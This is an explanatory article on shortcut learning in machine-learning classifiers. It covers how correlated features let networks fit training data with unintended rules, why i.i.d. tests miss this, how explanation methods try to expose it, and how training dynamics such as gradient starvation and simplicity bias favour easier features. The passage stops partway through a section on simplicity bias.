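# Shortcut learning in classes with correlated features, and the explanation methods that can expose it

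## What a shortcut is, and what explanation methods try to show

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system arrives at correct answers by using a feature its designers did not mean it to use. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program that detects grass will label most of them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition networks that seem to classify cows well but fail when the cows are not on grass. This failure can't be detected from the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. Explanation methods try to reveal such shortcuts by finding out which properties of an input a trained system encodes or uses. This is hard when nearly all members of a class share two features, because the data then provide little basis for telling the two apart.

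### Classifiers, training and activations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cow or sheep, or benign or malignant. Most classifiers that researchers examine for shortcuts are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable values, called weights. For a photograph, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is one score per class. The network usually scales these scores to add up to 1, like probabilities.

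Nobody writes the weights by hand. People collect examples and attach the correct class, the label, to each one. A training procedure then runs a few examples through the network and computes a single number, the loss, which is large when the correct class received a low score. It works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next few examples. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a network f and a loss ℓ, the whole process tries to make this average small:

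(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss formula contains inputs, labels and outputs, but no term for how the network gets from the inputs to the outputs. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does, a cow detector and a grass detector can reach the same loss. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* about a network that learns to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

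A network's internal activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), split a classifier into two parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of d numbers, and a final linear layer computes weighted sums of those numbers, using a different set of weights for each class. The list is a point in a d-dimensional activation space, where inputs that the network processes in similar ways end up near each other. When Le and colleagues plotted these points for two networks trained on bird photographs, pictures with the same kind of background tended to sit close together, in one network even when the birds belonged to different classes.

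### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Developers normally check a classifier by holding back some of the labelled examples, perhaps a fifth, and measuring accuracy on them after training. This catches overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. But developers usually pick the held-back examples at random from the same collection, which produces what statisticians call an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set. Features that occur together in the training examples therefore occur together about as often in the test examples. If 95% of the training cows stand on grass, so will roughly 95% of the test cows.

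In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. The network could therefore solve the task using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules pass any i.i.d. test, so these tests can't show which one the network learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between location and class.

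In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) got a result similar to the one from toy pictures, but with large networks, real photographs and a cue that people cannot see. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and randomly assigned each class one of 22 settings of JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files. Each photograph got its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a setting drawn at random. As p rose, the trained network's accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme, so a team with only those test photographs would have concluded that the network was improving. But accuracy fell on the original test photographs, markedly so for strong correlations.

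The researchers introduced that correlation themselves and made it far stronger than the one ImageNet already contains. Weaker correlations of this kind also occur in ordinary data. In a large set of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unexpected associations in models that combine images with text, starts from the observation that these newer models are still prone to shortcut learning.

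### The vocabulary

The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the designers want the classifier to use, such as the shape in the toy example or the animal in the cow photographs. A *secondary feature* is another property that occurs together with the intended feature in the training data, such as location or grass. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a secondary feature, scores well on data like the training data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Grass in a photograph becomes part of a shortcut only when a classifier relies on it.

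Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training examples and passes an i.i.d. test, but fails when the data change systematically, for instance when the objects move or change size. The intended solution keeps working under such changes. An overfitted rule differs from a shortcut because it fits the training examples but fails the i.i.d. test.

People decide which feature counts as intended, and the data do not contain that decision. In the bird example of Steinmann and colleagues, a waterbird photographed over land is still a waterbird, so the background is secondary. For someone sorting the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the bird the distraction, even though the correlation is the same.

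The same problem has several other names, often used without definitions. The most common is "spurious correlation". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the statistical sense of the term, a correlation that does not imply causation. Steinmann and colleagues instead define it relative to the task, calling a correlation between the target and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Under their definition, the spurious correlation is in the data, and a model has a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation.

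The two surveys define spurious correlations differently, which matters for features that always appear together. The formal definition in Ye and colleagues requires that the spurious attribute not predict the class and that it appear in more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, and that a correlation's strength should not determine whether it counts as spurious. Their view is the usable one for features that always appear together. If every cow in the data stood on grass and nothing else did, grass would predict "cow" without error, but it still wouldn't be part of what "cow" means.

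They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time over water. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when a photographer's signature might appear on all the waterbird pictures in a collection and on none of the landbird pictures.

In the study of causes, a "confounder" is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Steinmann and colleagues apply this definition to the bird example. If a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, then the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which are the intended feature. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the background instead, which is almost the reverse. The survey recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning and saying "shortcut" otherwise.

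The term "Clever Hans behaviour" comes from animal psychology. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that 89% of the answers were right when the horse could see the questioner, and 6% when large blinders blocked its view. Hans was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unintentionally made when the taps reached the correct number.

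In the public demonstrations, Clever Hans could always see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst used blinders to test whether the horse could still answer when he couldn't see that person. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. One of their image classifiers recognised horses largely by a photographer's tag. Steinmann and colleagues treat Clever Hans behaviour and shortcuts as the same thing.

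### Coloured patches and missed cancers

The harm a shortcut can do is easy to see in skin-cancer screening. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used a public archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions, 19,298 of them benign and 2,506 malignant. A coloured calibration patch lies next to the lesion in 46% of the benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard image network on 80% of the collection and then edited test photographs to see how the patches affected its predictions.

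They first removed the patches from photographs of benign lesions, using a second network to fill the gaps with artificial skin. The classifier's accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. So the classifier was using the patches, but it could still classify most of these lesions correctly without them.

Then they pasted coloured patches into photographs of malignant lesions. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier identifies as malignant, dropped from 88.6% to 19.1%. The patches changed the classification from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the photographs, or about 78% of those the classifier had identified correctly before the edit.

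Le and colleagues misreport this finding in their introduction as a failure to detect 68% of malignant cases when the patch is *absent*. In the original experiment, the network missed the cancers when the patch was *present*. Only this direction makes sense, because patches appeared only beside benign lesions in the training images.

The shortcut probably doesn't account for the whole 69.5%. Nauta and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the pasted patches covered something important, since filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no comparable drop. But they also trained a second classifier on photographs from which they had erased every patch, and its sensitivity still fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when patches appeared in malignant photographs. This classifier could not have learned from its training data that patches mean benign. The researchers suspect that its output became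 unreliable because a patch was unlike anything in that data. Some of the first classifier's errors may have the same cause.

The two classifiers perform similarly on the full, unedited test set. The one that relies on patches has a sensitivity of 90.2%, compared with 86.8% for the retrained one, so choosing by sensitivity would mean picking the wrong classifier. The classifier that relies on patches does slightly worse on benign lesions.

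Newer networks have the same problem. Le and colleagues trained five of them on photographs from the same archive and built a test set with patches pasted into malignant pictures. Average accuracy was between 83% and 86%, but worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of class and secondary feature that a classifier handles worst, was between 12% and 42%.

### What each kind of explanation takes in and gives out

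Nauta and colleagues could run their experiment because they already suspected the patches and could cut them out cleanly. They name these requirements as the main limitation of the approach. Often nobody suspects a particular feature, or the suspected feature is something like texture or tone of voice that a mask can't remove. Several families of explanation methods address the same question in other ways. All of them are post hoc, meaning they examine a classifier after it has been trained.

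Attribution maps start from a single input and a prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe them in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* as assigning a relevance score to each dimension of the input, in practice each pixel or word. The scores form a heatmap when they are laid over the photograph as colours. For a skin lesion, the bright area might fall on the lesion or on the patch.

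Probes and concept vectors work on a model's activations. Both need a concept, which is a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "has a patch", and labels showing which inputs have it. A set of labelled examples used to examine a finished model is an auditing dataset. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the concept from the activations, and the result is its accuracy. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in activation space that represents the concept. Methods built on CAVs score how much a class prediction depends on the concept.

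Sparse autoencoders also take in activations, from a very large number of inputs, but no concept labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. It outputs the dictionary and a short list of active features for each input. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

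A counterfactual is a copy of an input, changed as little as possible, that receives a different prediction. The method takes the original and the classifier and produces the copy, so that a person can compare it with the original. Steinmann and colleagues list, among other examples, a study of lung images in which researchers generated versions with a different COVID-19 status to see what had to change.

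Training-point ranking sorts the training examples by how much each influenced the model's prediction, or its loss, on one test input. If a classifier has labelled a malignant lesion benign, the top-ranked examples might be benign lesions with a coloured patch beside them.

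## Why a class with two tied features hides what was learned

In the skin-lesion archive, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions, but 54% of the benign photographs had no patch. A network that detected only patches would have got those photographs wrong, so learning about lesions too could have reduced its errors. But when two features are tied, meaning that they always or almost always occur together in the training data, a network can ignore either one and still make hardly any errors.

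### Four rules, two empty cells

If two features, A and B, can each be present or absent, every input falls into one of four cells: both present, both absent, only A, or only B. If the features are perfectly tied, every input in one class has both and every input in the other has neither, so the "only A" and "only B" cells are empty. Those cells would hold the conflict cases, which are inputs where the two features point to different classes.

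*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. Here A is "the animal is a cow" and B is "the ground is grass". The training data contain no cows on sand and no camels on grass.

A classifier that fits such data must answer correctly in the two filled cells. It can give either answer in each empty cell, so four rules are possible. In the table, "yes" means the rule assigns the input to the first class.

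| Rule | Both present | Both absent | Only A | Only B | Accuracy on the filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 100% |
| B | yes | no | no | yes | 100% |
| A and B | yes | no | no | no | 100% |
| A or B | yes | no | yes | yes | 100% |

If four networks apply these rules with equal confidence, they have the same training loss. They also get the same score on held-out data from the same collection, because its conflict cells are empty too. Lee and colleagues formalize this by defining the set of all classifiers whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two classifiers in the set make nearly identical predictions on data from that distribution, including examples they weren't trained on. When the features are perfectly tied, the set contains the grass detector even at ε = 0.

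Real networks can also combine the features, so that strong evidence for one outweighs weak evidence for the other. In a toy problem, Lee and colleagues placed training points in two opposite quadrants of a plane and trained 20 linear classifiers to fit those points but make different predictions elsewhere. The classifiers' boundaries covered the whole range of lines that separate the two groups, including the diagonal that weights both coordinates equally.

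Measuring the correlation in the data doesn't reveal which rule a network learned. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that we can't tell from this number alone whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They look at examples where the cue is present but the correct label isn't the one associated with it, and check whether the model predicts the associated label more often than it does without the cue. After also testing edits that removed the cues, they found that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on nine of ten candidate cues. RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data, relied on six, and the contradiction cues that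 affected BERT didn't affect RoBERTa in this way.

That first check needs examples in a conflict cell, and so does a recent formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, compare pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other, such as a cow on grass and a cow on sand. For each feature k, they average over the pairs that differ only in k:

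S(k) = average of [1 if the predictions match, else 0] − [1 if the true labels match, else 0]

The shortcut bias of a classifier towards the background is (S(animal) − S) / 2. A classifier that uses only the background gives different answers for the two cows, so S is −1. It gives the same answer for a cow and a camel on the same ground, so S(animal) is +1, and the bias is 1. A classifier that uses only the animal has a bias of 0. But if the conflict cells are empty, any two inputs either agree in both features or differ in both, so there are no pairs to average over and the bias is undefined.

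### What the label means

The table doesn't mark any rule as correct, because the correct rule depends on what the class is supposed to be. Two situations are common, and they lead to different errors.

In one, the label means A, and B only accompanies it. A collection of biographies containing only male professors and female nurses is an example, since the label means the occupation. Lee and colleagues take another example from earlier work, though its features are only partly tied. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that detects the drain (rule B) misses patients who haven't been treated yet, and they are the most important ones for a screening tool to find. It would also flag a patient who has a drain for some other reason. The rule "A and B" would still miss the untreated patients but would not make the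 second error, while "A or B" would make only the second.

In the other situation, the class requires both features, so a model that uses only one has learned half of the definition. Suppose the class is "iced coffee" and all the other training pictures show hot tea. A model that detects coffee will also accept hot coffee, one that detects ice will also accept iced tea, and one that detects either feature will accept both. None of the three misses an iced coffee, because every iced coffee contains coffee and ice. All their errors are false alarms, so a check that only counts how many true members the model finds will not detect them.

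This difference affects how to interpret an explanation. If a heatmap highlights the drain, there is a problem with the X-ray classifier. An iced-coffee classifier whose heatmap highlights the ice cubes is using one of the features it should, but it may still ignore the coffee.

The number of candidate rules also affects how many conflict cases an auditor needs. Lee and colleagues note that the label of a single cow in the desert can settle whether an animal classifier or a background classifier is right. One case is enough if those are the only two candidates. With all four rules, a desert cow labelled "cow" rules out "B" and "A and B" but leaves "A" and "A or B", so the auditor also needs a camel on grass to separate them.

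### Two conflict cases in a hundred

Perfect ties can arise by chance when a class is small. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and present half the time. The probability that it takes the same value in all n members of the class is 2^(1−n). That is 1 in 16 for five members and 1 in 512 for ten, but a photograph has thousands of incidental features, so some may still match by chance. Examples from the other class make a perfect tie less likely, because about half of them will share the value and break the tie. All m of them must have the opposite value for the tie to be perfect, which lowers the probability to 2^(1−n−m).

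A large dataset is unlikely to contain a perfect tie by chance, and even a tie with a real cause will often have a few exceptions. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, half of boats and half of cars. Nearly all the boats are on water and nearly all the cars are on roads, but 100 boats are on trailers on the road and 100 cars are in floodwater. These 200 conflict cases, where the object and the background don't match as usual, make up 2% of the collection.

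A classifier that follows the background gets 9,800 photographs right, which makes its accuracy 98% overall and 0% on the conflict cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training with the same split, where a rule based only on the spurious feature scores 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls the share of data on which the shortcut and the true rule agree the "spurious ratio". This ratio is 0.98 for the boats and cars, and would be 1 for a perfect tie and 0.5 for no correlation.

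A second classifier that recognises the boats and cars themselves, but makes mistakes on 3% of photographs of every kind, scores 97%. A team that picks the model with the higher test accuracy will pick the one that relies on the background.

The team's test set might not contain any conflict cases. In a random sample of 100 photographs, the expected number is two, but the probability of getting none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires examples from each conflict cell, and there is about a 60% chance that at least one cell is empty. If the sample contains a single boat on a trailer, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0% or 100%. A sample needs 149 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict case.

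Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran into this problem when they compared five methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a shortcut. Earlier evaluations often had plenty of conflict cases in their validation data, the held-out examples used to choose between models and settings. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation as strong there as in training, and found that the few remaining conflict cases made these choices unreliable. Because a network can memorise a handful of conflict cases during training, as they also note, even perfect training accuracy does not rule out a shortcut.

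Four of the five methods can't be applied when both conflict cells are empty. Two need examples from all four cells, and two need at least one class that occurs both with and without the secondary feature. The fifth creates its own conflict cases by altering existing images.

### The cost of separating two effects

An auditor could try to get around the shortage with statistics: run the classifier on many photographs, record its scores, and estimate how much the object and the background each contribute. In the simplest version,

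score = a·A + b·B + noise

where A and B are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the correlation between them, n the number of photographs and σ² the variance of the noise. Ordinary least squares then estimates a and b, each with variance

σ² / (n(1 − r²))

To estimate the separate effects as precisely as with unrelated features, the auditor needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many photographs. This factor is 1 when the features are unrelated, about 10 at r = 0.95 and about 50 at r = 0.99. For the boats and cars, r is 0.96, so the auditor needs about 13 times as many. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no number of photographs is enough.

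By contrast, the variance of the sum a + b is 2σ² / (n(1 + r)), which falls as the correlation rises. The auditor can therefore know the two features' combined contribution very precisely while knowing almost nothing about how it divides between them. These factors are only a guide for a neural network, which is not a linear formula, but the shortage of informative examples is the same.

### The beer reviews

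The boats and cars example is invented, but Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on real text in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, controlling how closely two features agreed. They used beer reviews with separate ratings for aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The task was to predict the palate rating, one of four levels from 0.4 to 1.0. Each input joined a palate review to an aroma review, possibly of a different beer, so the aroma text had no bearing on the correct answer.

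In the training data, λ was the probability that a palate review was paired with an aroma review of the same rating. At λ = 1, there were no cases where the ratings conflicted. The normal test set contained only matching ratings, and the "anti-test" set contained only conflicting ones: palate reviews rated 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 were paired with aroma reviews rated 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model from Meta, on both test sets.

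| λ in training | BERT, normal test | BERT, anti-test | Llama 3 8B, normal test | Llama 3 8B, anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| 0.8 | 90.2% | 84.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 91.2% | 69.5% | 77.9% | 50.1% |

The normal test does not reveal what BERT learned. As λ rises from 0.6 to 1, BERT's accuracy on the normal test stays within one point, while its accuracy on the anti-test drops by 18 points.

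Even at λ = 1, BERT must have used both the aroma text and the palate text. Every aroma rating in the anti-test is the wrong answer for palate, so a model that read only the aroma text would have scored close to zero, but BERT scored 69.5%.

At λ = 0.8, none of the three Llama models that Zhou and colleagues tested lost noticeable accuracy on the anti-test. At λ = 1, Llama 3 8B lost 28 points, Llama 2 13B lost 9 and Llama 2 7B lost 2. The first two averages are uncertain because the loss varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points. When the features were perfectly tied, the one a given run relied on seems to have been partly a matter of luck. Zhou and colleagues tested no settings between 0.8 and 1, the range where conflict cases are as rare as boats on trailers.

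There seems to be no independent replication. Two of the researchers, Zhou and Zhu (2024), soon reused a different version of the beer data in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. Its secondary feature was whether the added text discussed aroma or appearance, regardless of the rating. In a single training run, an ordinarily trained BERT reached 95.4% on average and 90.0% on the worst group. This effect is much milder, and the experiment doesn't test agreement between ratings.

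The tie is realistic. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026) reports that aroma and palate are not independent in ordinary beer reviews (chi-squared = 384, p ≈ 10⁻⁸¹). The test shows that a link exists, but not how strong it is, because chi-squared also grows with the number of reviews.

### Who decides which feature is intended

The researchers in the beer experiment specified palate as the intended feature, but the data at λ = 1 would look the same if the task had been to predict aroma.

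Lee and colleagues used a dataset in which each input is a handwritten digit next to a photograph. The training set has only two combinations: a zero with a car, and a one with a truck. When the researchers recombined digits and photographs freely, three existing training methods did no better than 50%, which is what a classifier that reads only the digit would score. Lee and colleagues got above 75% by training two classifiers that disagree with each other and then choosing between them. They could choose by labelling a few of the new combinations, or by looking at heatmaps, which showed that one classifier used the digit and the other used the photograph. Either way, they had to know already that the photograph was the feature that counted, because both features predict the training labels equally well.

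A formal definition doesn't supply this knowledge either. Li and colleagues define a "core" feature as one that matches the true labels on every possible input. If the possible inputs include only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and the ground both qualify. The definition separates them only if the possible inputs also include a case such as a cow on sand, and a person has to label that image.

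Whether a class requires one feature or both can depend on its purpose. A dealer sorting photographs of boats for sale will want to include boats on trailers, but a harbour office counting vessels afloat will want to exclude them, so its class requires both the boat and the water.

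## Why training favours the easier feature

When two features are correlated, several rules can fit the training data equally well, but each training run ends with only one of them. Chance partly determines which one, as the Llama runs on the beer reviews suggested. But training changes the weights in small steps, so it favours features that lower the loss in fewer steps.

### A classifier with two weights

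The effect already appears in a classifier with only two weights, where a little algebra is enough to work it out. Let the label y be +1 or −1. In every training example the intended feature x₁ equals y, and the secondary feature x₂ equals αy, with α greater than 1. The features are perfectly tied and differ only in size. The classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the sign of s. Both weights start at zero. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = ys is the margin. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence.

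Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight downhill by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, one step gives

change in w₁ = η · g

change in w₂ = η · g · α

where g = 1/(1 + e^m). The factor g is the same for both weights because it depends only on the score. So w₂ grows α times as fast as w₁, and since both started at zero, w₂ = αw₁ after every step. The two features then contribute w₁x₁ = w₁y and w₂x₂ = α²w₁y to the score. The size difference counts twice: the larger feature gets a larger weight, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by the larger feature.

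With α = 3, the secondary feature supplies nine tenths of the score. In a conflict case with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −3, the score is w₁ − 9w₁ = −8w₁, so the classifier follows the secondary feature, as it does in every conflict case. A much smaller size difference would have the same result. With α = 1.1, the secondary feature supplies only 55% of the score, but that is enough to decide the sign.

More training data doesn't help, because every example changes the weights in the same ratio. Small random starting weights make little difference, because w₂ − αw₁ keeps its initial value throughout training and matters less as the weights grow. Rescaling the features to the same size would remove the bias. Statisticians routinely do this with the columns of a table, but a photograph doesn't store a feature such as grass as a separate column that can be rescaled.

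### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the two-weight example, both features have perfect predictivity, but the secondary one is more available.

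To vary these properties separately, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, z_s for the secondary feature and z_c for the intended ("core") feature:

z_s = yμ_s + noise

z_c = yμ_c + noise

The noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation σ. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and the researchers set it by choosing μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 90% requires μ = 1.28. The classifier receives a list of 100 numbers in place of the hidden values,

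x = α_s z_s u_s + α_c z_c u_c

where u_s and u_c are random directions of length 1. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how much more available the secondary feature is. In some experiments the researchers also passed a feature through layers of a random network, which makes it harder to recover.

They then ran each trained model on n = 900 test inputs, spread evenly over a grid of z_s and z_c values, and computed

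reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

where ŷ is 1 if the model predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. Reliance is +1 for a model that follows only the secondary feature and −1 for one that follows only the intended feature. Even an ideal classifier may use the secondary feature to some extent, because two noisy clues can be better than one. The shortcut bias is therefore the model's reliance minus the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier.

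In the main experiments, the intended feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the noise correlation was 0.6. When the secondary feature was equally predictive, networks relied more on it if it was more available. With a large enough availability ratio, they did so even when it was less predictive. For example, when the secondary feature has a predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight, but networks trained with an availability ratio of 64 were still biased towards the secondary feature. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), than in otherwise identical linear networks.

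Hermann and colleagues found a similar bias in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on drawings of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The larger the shape that carried the secondary feature, the more biased the network became towards that feature. This may help explain why image networks so often use backgrounds, which tend to fill more of a photograph than the object does. As the background in bird photographs became more predictive, the network's accuracy on conflict cases fell further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised that accuracy. Text has no equally obvious measure of size, so researchers have to find out by experiment which features a model learns most easily.

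Outside artificial data, how well a feature predicts the label is hard to separate from its availability, meaning how easily a network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learns a secondary feature more easily as the feature's correlation with the true label rises. The paper also found an unexpected shortcut in a set of bird photographs. A network that had not been pretrained at first gave every photograph the same answer, apparently because most of the birds were landbirds.

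### When a linear classifier is unbiased

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, but the linear classifier in the derivation above took 90% of its score from the secondary feature. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues used noisy features, while the tied features in the derivation were perfect.

Noisy features are often wrong on different examples. If both have a predictivity of 0.9 and the noise correlation is 0.6, about 12% of the examples are conflict cases. These cases give the loss a single minimum, which a linear classifier will reach from any starting point if it trains for long enough. Feature scale doesn't affect what the classifier does at that minimum. If the secondary feature is 64 times larger, its best weight is 64 times smaller, so its contribution to the score stays the same. In the derivation, however, all pairs of weights with the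 same value of w₁ + αw₂ have exactly the same loss, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the step sizes.

Noise in the secondary feature doesn't always remove the bias. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied linear classifiers whose inputs contain a perfect intended feature, an imperfect secondary feature and other coordinates that are only noise. The intended feature alone is enough to classify every training example correctly, but many other rules also fit. Here gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues proved that this solution can depend more on the secondary feature than on the intended one when conflict cases, where the two features disagree, are rare enough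 and the secondary feature and the number of coordinates are large enough. A large feature needs only a small weight, and the classifier can use the noise coordinates to fit the few conflict cases one by one.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a ratio to describe when a max-margin classifier relies on a secondary feature. Suppose a classifier may use only the intended features. Let A be the size of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of 1, and let B be the size of the smallest weights that do so for the conflict cases alone. If B/A is close to 0, the max-margin classifier must rely substantially on the secondary feature. If B/A is close to 1, it can rely on that feature only a little. When the features are perfectly tied, there are no conflict cases to fit, so B is zero.

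Nonlinear networks can be biased toward the more available feature even when both features are noisy. Hermann and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, using several approximations. If two features are equally predictive, such a network is always more sensitive to the more available one. Otherwise, its relative sensitivity depends on each feature's size multiplied by its μ, so the network can be more sensitive to a large enough feature than to a more predictive one. The theorem gives little information about the strength of the bias, because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

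### Gradient starvation

An earlier explanation of shortcut learning also relies on the factor g from the derivation. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where it is about 75 times smaller. So once one feature has produced large margins on nearly all the training examples, those examples barely change any weights, including the ones the network could have used to learn another feature. This did not affect the ratio in the two-weight classifier, because the updates to both weights shrank together. But it matters if the network needs more time to learn the intended feature, for instance because it has to combine edges into a shape first.

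*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example and another in only some. Learning the frequent feature removes most of the gradient before the network has properly learned the rarer one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data, and z_j the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

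dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

which means that strengthening feature i makes the network respond less to feature j. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in very wide networks, for two classes and two features whose learning is weakly linked. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this definition mixes predictivity with availability, so it can't show which of the two is responsible.

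Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

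If gradient starvation is the cause, keeping the gradients from shrinking should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on large scores to the loss, which discourages the network from becoming very confident because of one feature. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. So the training data contained enough information to recognise blond men much better than the ordinary network did. However, the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, which may account for some of the gain.

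In another test, on coloured handwritten digits, colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% by letting the network learn the shapes as well as the colours. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained with and without the penalty both still predicted from colour and scored 9.4%. This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than the hair task, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. That made colour more predictive than shape during training, so using colour was a sound way to predict the training labels.

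### Simplicity bias

A feature may also be hard to learn because the rule that uses it is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have high values and all negative examples have low ones, and four if the two classes alternate over five intervals.

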